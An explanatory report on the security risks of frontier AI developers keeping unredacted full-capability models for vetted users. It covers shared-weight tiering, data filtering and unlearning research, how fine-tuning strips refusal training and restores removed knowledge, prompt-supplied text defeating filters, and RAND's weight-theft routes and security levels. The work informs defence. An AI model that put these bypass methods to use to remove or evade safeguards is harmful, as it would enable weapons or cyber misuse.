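# Security risks of keeping unredacted frontier AI models for vetted users

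## What is a retained unredacted model, and who has one today?

A retained unredacted model is a full-capability AI model that its developer keeps for a small group of approved users, while the public gets a version without some of its hazardous knowledge. Developers consider this arrangement because much of what a large language model learns is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Knowledge of virology helps both a laboratory developing a vaccine and someone trying to make a pathogen deadlier. Skill at finding software flaws is useful to engineers who patch them and to criminals who exploit them.

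A developer with such a model can offer the capability to everyone and accept the misuse. It can withhold the capability from everyone, which leaves vaccine laboratories and network defenders without help. Or it can treat vetted users differently from everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post on research with AE Studio, says this third approach should ideally limit the dangerous capability tightly, give trusted users access to it, and preserve performance on all other tasks. The post also concedes that current safeguards are imperfect.

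A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. The weights are files, so anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware and alter it without the developer's involvement.

Redaction means removing hazardous knowledge or capability from the model itself. A developer can remove hazardous documents from the training data (data filtering) or train a finished model further so that it no longer shows certain knowledge (unlearning). Safeguards leave the knowledge in place and restrict what the model outputs. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests; classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers; and monitoring of how customers use the product. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging requests that gets past these defences, can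 still get the hazardous knowledge from the model.

The retained model is the full-capability version that the developer keeps for vetted users. The privileged tier consists of those users and any of their accounts and systems that have permission to use the model.

People can gain unauthorized access to a retained model's abilities in three ways. First, an intruder or a disloyal employee can copy the weights out of the developer's systems. Second, someone can misuse access to the model without taking the weights. Members of a private Discord channel did this when they used a contractor's credentials to reach an earlier restricted Claude model. Bloomberg uncovered the incident, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises it. Third, someone can train another model on the retained model's answers, a technique known as distillation, so that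 it acquires some of the same abilities.

### Three places to keep the same knowledge

A developer has at least three ways to build a public product that will not help with a cyberattack and a restricted product that will. Customers would notice little difference between these designs, but their security differs greatly because each stores the hazardous knowledge in a different place.

The simplest design uses shared weights. The developer trains one model and uses different safeguards to screen requests from the public and from vetted laboratories. Every copy of the weights the developer runs therefore has the full capability, including the copies that serve the public. A thief who copied the weights from a machine behind the public product would have the retained model without the classifiers, which are separate systems.

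A developer can instead keep two separate models, one redacted and one full. Only the full model's weights contain the full capability, so the developer can confine them to a few well-guarded machines, and a thief who takes the public model gets only what redaction missed. With data filtering, the developer needs two training runs to produce one version that can discuss advanced virology and one that cannot. Anthropic calls this expense prohibitive for frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time. Unlearning is cheaper because the developer starts from a finished model. A full version therefore always exists first, and the developer has to decide whether to keep or delete it, whereas with filtering a full version exists only if somebody pays to train one.

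The remaining design is a single model with a detachable part. The developer trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in one portion of the weights, which it can then delete from the public copies and keep for vetted users. (A related idea locks the capability behind a secret key.) The full capability is present wherever the hazardous portion and the general weights are together. If the developer stores the hazardous portion separately and attaches it only on the machines that serve vetted users, the exposure resembles that of two separate models, for roughly the cost of one training run. If it ships the complete model everywhere and switches the portion off for the public, a thief who steals any copy gets the full capability, as with shared weights.

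Only the last two designs involve redaction. The shared-weights design has a retained model but no redacted one, and the companies with known commercial tiers have mostly chosen it.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

The clearest case is a pair of products that Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, describes the two as configurations of one new model with the same underlying weights.

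A set of classifiers separates them. When a Fable 5 user sends a request, the classifiers check whether it involves cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, or the development of frontier AI systems. The full model answers unless a classifier triggers, in which case the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model in the range at launch. Anthropic's own apps make this switch automatically and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and states the reason, but developers can opt in to having the weaker model answer.

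Anthropic reported at the launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions the product performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8, because the product routes those questions to Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake Fable 5 for a redacted model that lacks cybersecurity knowledge.

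One set of weights can support more than two tiers. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The company can create these tiers without training anything new, which probably explains much of the design's commercial appeal. Other controls stay in place when a safeguard is lifted for one group. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on both products so that it could look for misuse, including attacks spread over many requests.

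Anthropic's published evaluations show how capable the shared weights are. The company treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with only a basic technical background, though it admits that it cannot be fully confident either way. It judged that the model fell short of its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise that weighed heavily, three generalist biologists and three plant pathology specialists, all with doctorates, were each paired with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI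 tools. The sample was small and the task was benign, but the exercise suggests that the model, whose weights also underlie the public product, can make up for missing specialist knowledge.

Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It said it did not believe such states were prioritising this.

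Anthropic has kept this design through two upgrades and a summer suspension of both products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published by Anthropic, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. R&D World also reported that the two have identical weights. By then, flagged life-science questions went to a newer fallback model, Opus 5. Selected American organisations could get Mythos 5.1 by invitation through a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic had developed with the US government.

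On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions, which are again one model under two names. By the company's figures, the two perform almost the same when the safeguards don't intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

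Access to the tier has changed more than the technology has. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The same article notes that business customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This access is narrower than an open conversation because the tool has a fixed purpose, but it widens the set of accounts and systems that touch the retained model. Monitoring has also become a little less uniform, since some cyber programme customers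 who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's privileged tier extends beyond Mythos to two of its ordinary commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on which security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. When the public and privileged versions share weights, the developer can create an unrestricted counterpart to any sufficiently capable public model by switching off the screening.

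### OpenAI's levels of cyber access

OpenAI began with a similar design and has since moved some way from it. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards. Defenders who passed a check of their identity and purpose could join Trusted Access for Cyber and use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification and stricter account security, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

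OpenAI illustrated the steps with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of an exploit for a publicly known vulnerability. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or offered defensive substitutes such as a version scanner. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable test server and the documentation. The second request was to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and proposed a way for the user to check their own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow and confirmed that it worked on a local test machine.

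The first and second levels use the same weights, since OpenAI relaxed the classifiers around an existing model. GPT-5.5-Cyber must have different weights from the public model, because OpenAI trained it to be more permissive on security tasks. But OpenAI also said it did not intend this first preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The extra training changed which requests the model would carry out, and the public model still had about the same knowledge of how to attack software. A thief would therefore have gained most of the same ability to attack software from either set of weights.

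On November 5, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that the company had trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. These customers come from Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's access programme for offensive testing. Daybreak Blue serves defenders, some of whom complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models without guardrails.

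*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, a Vanguard USA article relaying reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, quotes OpenAI as claiming that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship, on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request." This indicates that Astra refuses some cyber requests and usually does worse on those it accepts, so part of the gap is in ability and would remain if OpenAI relaxed Astra's safeguards. The claim rests on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, though the company supported it with a preview in which GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox.

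Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are the closest thing on the market to a pair of separate public and restricted models. But OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by adding skill to a restricted model, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it removed cyber knowledge from Astra. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls GPT-6 Cyber "an Astra model". If that means OpenAI started from Astra's weights, the public and restricted models share a base. Guarding GPT-6 Cyber more closely would then protect the added skill, but Astra's existing knowledge would remain in the weights behind the public product.

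### Is anyone running a redacted pair?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a commercial product that pairs a redacted public model with a full one, or one whose public copies lack a detachable part. Anthropic has gone furthest in research. It has experimented with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data, and with AE Studio it has tested GRAM, a modular method that confines each hazardous subject to removable neurons. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. In the same post, it describes current practice across the industry as classifiers and refusal training.

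This does not prove that nobody does it, because developers have no duty to announce what they leave out of their training data, and some may filter quietly. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions filtering during training, but as part of data cleaning, and the biology results show that much dual-use knowledge survived. A developer can also filter partially and still give all users the same weights, by dropping the worst documents from the training data and relying on safeguards for the rest. The full pair, with a redacted model for the public and an unredacted one for a few users, remains undocumented. For now, evidence about privileged access can come from products with real customers, but evidence about redaction has to come largely from research models, which in the GRAM experiments had at most 5 billion parameters (individual weights).

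### Versions without safeguards for testing

A developer can have a retained model even when no customer is allowed to use one. Testers assessing how dangerous a model is need a version that does not refuse, because refusals would hide what it can do. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used what it calls a helpful-only version, an earlier snapshot without the harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic did not directly compare this version's performance with the finished model's, but expected the risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. On a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks, the helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperformed.

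Theft of the helpful-only version would be worse in one respect than theft of Mythos 5. Someone who stole Mythos 5 would have to train it further to remove whatever refusal training is built into its weights, and Anthropic has already done most of that work in the helpful-only version.

People outside the company's research staff use these versions too. Internal and external specialists, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, tested whether the helpful-only snapshot could help with biological and chemical weapons. Five three-person teams used it in a trial of catastrophic biological scenarios. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators to test different iterations of its models, including some without harmlessness training. Its testing programme therefore forms a small privileged tier, with different members and a different purpose from the commercial one.

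Developers also hold models they have not released at all. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest system card, notes that Anthropic has an internal model distinct from Mythos 5.2. It also notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, received an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the one on sale. This doesn't show that these models lack safeguards, but it does show that a company has to guard more weights than those of its public models.

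Redacting the public model would not by itself change this. A developer that uses unlearning still has the original weights when it finishes, and it will want them to measure how much the procedure removed. A developer that filters its data from the start never needs to have a full model, but it may still train a smaller unfiltered one for comparison, as the GRAM researchers did. Whether a retained model exists therefore depends on what the developer trains and keeps. A company can have one to protect without ever offering customers a privileged tier.

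## How well does missing knowledge protect a model that an attacker holds?

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. The classifiers remain on the developer's machines, and the developer cannot monitor the thief's requests because they never reach its servers. Refusal training does come with the weights, but the thief can reverse it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Examples of complying with requests that the model used to decline teach it to comply.

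Fine-tuning works quickly here because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, cites Jain and colleagues' argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, makes the same point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who steals a model can do much the same things with it as someone who downloads one, so experiments on open-weight models are also evidence about theft.

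A thief whose model never learned virology can remove every refusal and still get poor answers about virology. To get good answers, the thief has to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable text and computing power. Researchers therefore measure the protection by how much adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by an attacker who holds the weights, it takes to restore the capability.

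### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether filtering could pass this test. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion from a mixture with more instructive and specialist material. The models differed only in their training text, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

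The filter had two stages. The researchers used an existing language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked whether each of the other documents was actually about the hazardous subject. Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier ran on less than a tenth of the documents, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

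The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Its "strong" filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

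To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about chance on that version, and their results on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

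The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens of the biology papers, adjusting its weights about 10,000 times. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models improved, but they still did worse on the test than the unfiltered model did without any extra training.

Circuit breaking, the method compared with filtering, trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. It matched filtering in the tests before the attack, but a little fine-tuning on biology papers restored the knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also defeated circuit breaking, so the attacker did not need hazardous documents. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged.

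O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Part of that money paid for exam questions, which an attacker would not need, but WMDP covers only harmless proxies, and the researchers think it may be much harder to find experts who could assemble truly hazardous material. Data costs would probably deter an amateur who downloaded a model, but a state able to steal frontier weights could also employ biologists. EleutherAI, in its plain-language account of the work, *Deep Ignorance*, describes its models as resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

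The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the altered papers to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

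Filtering also seems to work better for some hazards than others. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models sometimes became easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a filter can find. If they are right, the results for biology may not apply to skills such as attacking software, which a model builds up from ordinary material.

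### How completely a filter removes knowledge

Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% relative fall on a test of harmful capabilities, with no significant loss on harmless ones.

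The test was again multiple choice, and guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, or 8.7 points above guessing, and the filtered model scored 30.8%, or 5.8 points above. The margin over guessing fell by a third, or 2.9 points, so about two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Because even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, the test could show only a small drop, and the result is a poor guide to what the same filter would do to a frontier model.

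One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that *Deep Ignorance* filtered more broadly. Its word list removed a great deal of legitimate biology along with the hazardous papers, while Anthropic's classifier looked specifically for harmful content. The studies also used different data and models, so this comparison is rough.

Chen and colleagues found that a filter's accuracy on test documents was a poor guide to its usefulness. A large model prompted to spot hazardous text did best on artificial examples, ahead of a much smaller classifier fine-tuned for the job. But when they combined the two to filter real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful test than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the artificial examples did not resemble real documents closely enough. They left fine-tuning their filtered models on harmful data to future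 work, so the 33% figure was measured without an attack.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can remove more unwanted material while losing less useful text. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence on food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can take out only that sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested two versions of this method. In loss masking, the model can read the unwanted tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a blank placeholder replaces them.

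The study's models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities, so it tested filtering by removing medical knowledge as a stand-in while trying to preserve biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing individual medical tokens from the training data left the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

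### Absent knowledge and hidden knowledge

The factor of 7,000 measures how much knowledge the model lacked before any attack, and undoing the filter takes far less effort than that figure suggests. To measure that effort, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on biomedical articles from PubMed until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same to a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a trained model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards random values. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing removal took 13 times as many.

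Before the attack, the RMU model showed less medical knowledge than the filtered models, but that knowledge returned almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A developer who tested the models only before the attack would have ranked the protections in the wrong order.

Unlearning is fragile because it starts with a model that already has the knowledge and may only hide it. A tester can check for hidden knowledge by retraining the model on some of the facts it has supposedly forgotten and testing it on the rest. If the model recovers facts that weren't in the retraining data, those facts were still in its weights.

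*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of relevant samples fully restored the knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security that models had supposedly forgotten. Some attacks aimed at the biology also restored computer security knowledge, which suggests that this knowledge was still in the models, since biology papers could hardly have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues' review of the wider literature found that attackers consistently undid existing protections within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

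*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a more artificial case, in which researchers edited a single secret out of a model and then trained the model on that secret again. The secret came back within one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. This speed is weak evidence that the secret had survived the edit, since the retraining supplied the answer. Better evidence is that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, still detected the secret's trace perfectly after the edit.

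A better test compares unlearned models with one that never saw the data. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten material. A model trained without that material stayed ignorant of it throughout, while a model treated with RMU rebounded sharply. The researchers' new way of updating the weights reduced the rebound for every unlearning method they tried, and one combination ended close to the model that had never seen the data. Retraining on forgotten material also weakened another recent method, *BLADE* (2026), and the rival method tested beside it.

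*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It removed facts on five topics from a model, retrained the model on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. After 1,000 steps of retraining, the model answered 9 correctly. In a test within one topic, the model was retrained on 10 questions and answered only 1 of the remaining 10 correctly. By the test for hidden knowledge, these facts were largely gone. The tests were small, though, and erasing a few isolated facts is much easier than erasing a field such as virology, where each fact supports many others.

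Methods may improve, but a developer using unlearning today should assume that someone who steals the redacted model can recover much of what it was meant to remove. Unlearning can still make the public product safer as long as users can reach it only through the developer's servers.

### How little text can undo a filter

Filtering looks weaker in another recent experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters after removing the fifth of the training text that a classifier ranked as most medical. An attacker needed 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, or roughly 75,000 words, to make the largest filtered model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up after 305 million tokens.

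Much of this difference probably comes from how the two teams defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the words of medical articles. A model can improve at this by picking up their vocabulary and layout, and the unfiltered model that set the target had no extra training on PubMed. *Deep Ignorance* measured how well a model answers factual questions, which is harder to improve by imitating a style. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most effective training schedule for the attacker against each model. Model size and subject differed as well, so none of these explanations is certain. But 300 million tokens is clearly not a general figure for how much training it takes to break a filter.

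Glarou and Jaggi propose a way to make the missing knowledge harder for an attacker to restore. While training on filtered text, every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on strongly medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Token-level filtering required 0.23 million, and RMU applied on top of document filtering required 0.15 million. The new method's advantage was a factor of 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size. The method made the model somewhat worse at biology, the neighbouring subject, and 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.010% of the model's training text.

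All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the effect of scale remains uncertain. Both the token-level and the *DETER* results improved with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that filtering misses.

Companies could answer this question but have published little. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from an open-weight model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues observe that no developer that mentions such filtering gives precise details of how much it removed or how it judged the filtering's success.

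### Text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model, because filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the question. When the models also saw the abstract containing the answer, the filtered ones did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

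Circuit breaking helped a filtered model resist the open-book questions, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune circuit breaking away and then supply the text, and none of the defences tested withstood that combination.

The open-book test makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice, because the model receives exactly the right passage with nothing misleading around it, which EleutherAI compares to perfect retrieval. Someone planning an attack has to find the relevant papers, judge which are reliable and notice what they leave out. The test also measures reading comprehension more than the ability to carry out a project. Multiple-choice scores don't show whether a filtered model would do worse at these harder tasks because it doesn't know what to look for, or whether a very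 capable one would work that out as it reads.

### Does search make filtering pointless?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, cited this weakness in a post on X explaining why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He granted the method's main attraction, that nobody would need to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if the model could not help with such weapons. But removing only information directly about them had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Going further would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists.

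Wei expected the problem to grow as models do their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried filtering, but it did not give enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred classifiers, which it can update when new jailbreaks appear.

In the online discussion that followed, one commenter extended the argument to a perfect filter, one that left no trace of the hazardous knowledge in the weights, left everything else intact, and could not be undone by any amount of fine-tuning. The commenter argued that the model could still find the knowledge by searching the web and reasoning about the results. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it while it runs, and a developer who could do either well enough would not need the filter. Another commenter added that a sufficiently intelligent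 model could work out dangerous technologies from first principles, as people once did.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account lacked the details needed to judge it. He asked how rigorous Anthropic's filter was, whether the tests were textbook questions or tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, because his own team had found that adding general biology prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. His models scored near chance on WMDP but lost little on university-level biology.

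O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid harming science. A developer could train on filtered data to make the model that more than 99% of people use, then train a copy further on the removed material for registered users such as biologists. That copy would be a retained model and would have the same security problems as any other.

In his reply, he argued that companies can debate the costs and benefits of filtering only because their closed models have other safeguards. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, little stops them from extracting whatever the weights contain. The same is true of stolen weights, because the developer can't monitor how the thief uses them.

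The argument that monitoring makes filtering unnecessary depends on the developer running the model. After a theft, the developer can no longer monitor the model, and the thief can train away any learned reluctance to search for hazardous material, so missing knowledge may be the only protection left.

Wei's doubt about whether missing knowledge is sufficient protection remains unresolved. The thief can connect the stolen model to a search engine or paste papers into the prompt, with nobody monitoring what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who has such a search tool gains little from the model, since a person could use the tool directly. That argument is convincing when the attacker wants a fact stated plainly in a published paper, but less so when the attacker must combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed. The model's general reasoning could help with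 those tasks even if its training data contained no hazardous text. Filtering therefore protects best against a thief who lacks the right documents or the expertise to recognise them.

Filtering can also make monitoring more effective while the developer still runs the model. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the relevant background would have to look up a hazardous subject and then reason about it at length in writing. This would give classifiers much more text to examine than an answer from memory would, and should make jailbreaks harder. A developer that expects its classifiers to miss some attacks therefore has a reason to filter even if nobody steals the weights.

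Because a filtered model can use text supplied to it, a developer might have less need to keep an unredacted one. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could give the filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A thief who stole the weights would still need the documents. The developer would have to guard the database as well as the weights, and vetted users would have a model that can read about the subject but was not trained on it.

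## How could the retained model's weights be stolen?

A developer that keeps a full-capability model must stop anyone from copying its weights, because no other loss is as hard to repair. When someone misuses an account, the developer can close it, fix whatever let the person in and read the logs. It can do none of this once the weights are stolen. The thief escapes the developer's safeguards or can train them away, and can share copies that the developer can't recall.

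A thief also avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief still needs suitable hardware and has to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Someone who stole the training data or the code instead would still have to pay for a training run.

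Someone who steals the retained model doesn't have to restore missing knowledge, as they would with a redacted model. The stolen copy gets no upgrades and falls behind the developer's newer models, but it keeps whatever hazardous knowledge it had when it was stolen.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes, in nine categories, by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. It looked for evidence that attackers had used each route. Where it found none, it kept the route only if most of the experts who commented thought the route likely to emerge, or if several said that secret cases existed.

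| Category | Routes | What it involves, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in the developer's software |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff or obtaining their passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a misconfigured system or a less protected copy |
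| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that have no outside connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising the suppliers of equipment, software or services |
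| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting employees, or getting an accomplice hired |

Most of these types of attack would be familiar to a bank or a defence contractor. Strong protection against one does little against the others, so a developer could keep its weights in a well-secured data centre and still lose them through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup. Forgotten copies are a particular risk for a retained model, because researchers and testers often need their own versions.

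The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They also agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what the most capable states can do. RAND thinks its estimates for states are more likely to be too low than too high. Intruders from these states usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

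### Five attackers and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) levels, based on the resources behind them. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate effort. OC3 includes major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 and OC5 attacks both come mainly from states, but OC5 attacks involve more effort. A leading intelligence agency can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 for its top priorities.

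The experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight routes were probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND used these scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, a system at SL2 can probably stop OC2 attackers, and so on. Each level includes all the measures of the level below.

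SL1 is largely what a company gets by using modern commercial products sensibly: access controls, multifactor authentication, software updates and some encryption. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the developer applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, tracks every copy, logs sensitive actions, guards its data centres, and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

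SL3 does address them, mainly by limiting who can access the weights and how. Authorised staff work through software designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer runs a programme to detect insider threats, hires elite outside teams to attack its systems, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also needs two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get through one.

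SL4 relies more on hardware. The developer isolates the machines that store the weights, physically limits how fast data can leave them, and bans other devices from the area. It audits the code in its hardware and, where available, uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even from the machine's operator. An SL5 system could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber powers.

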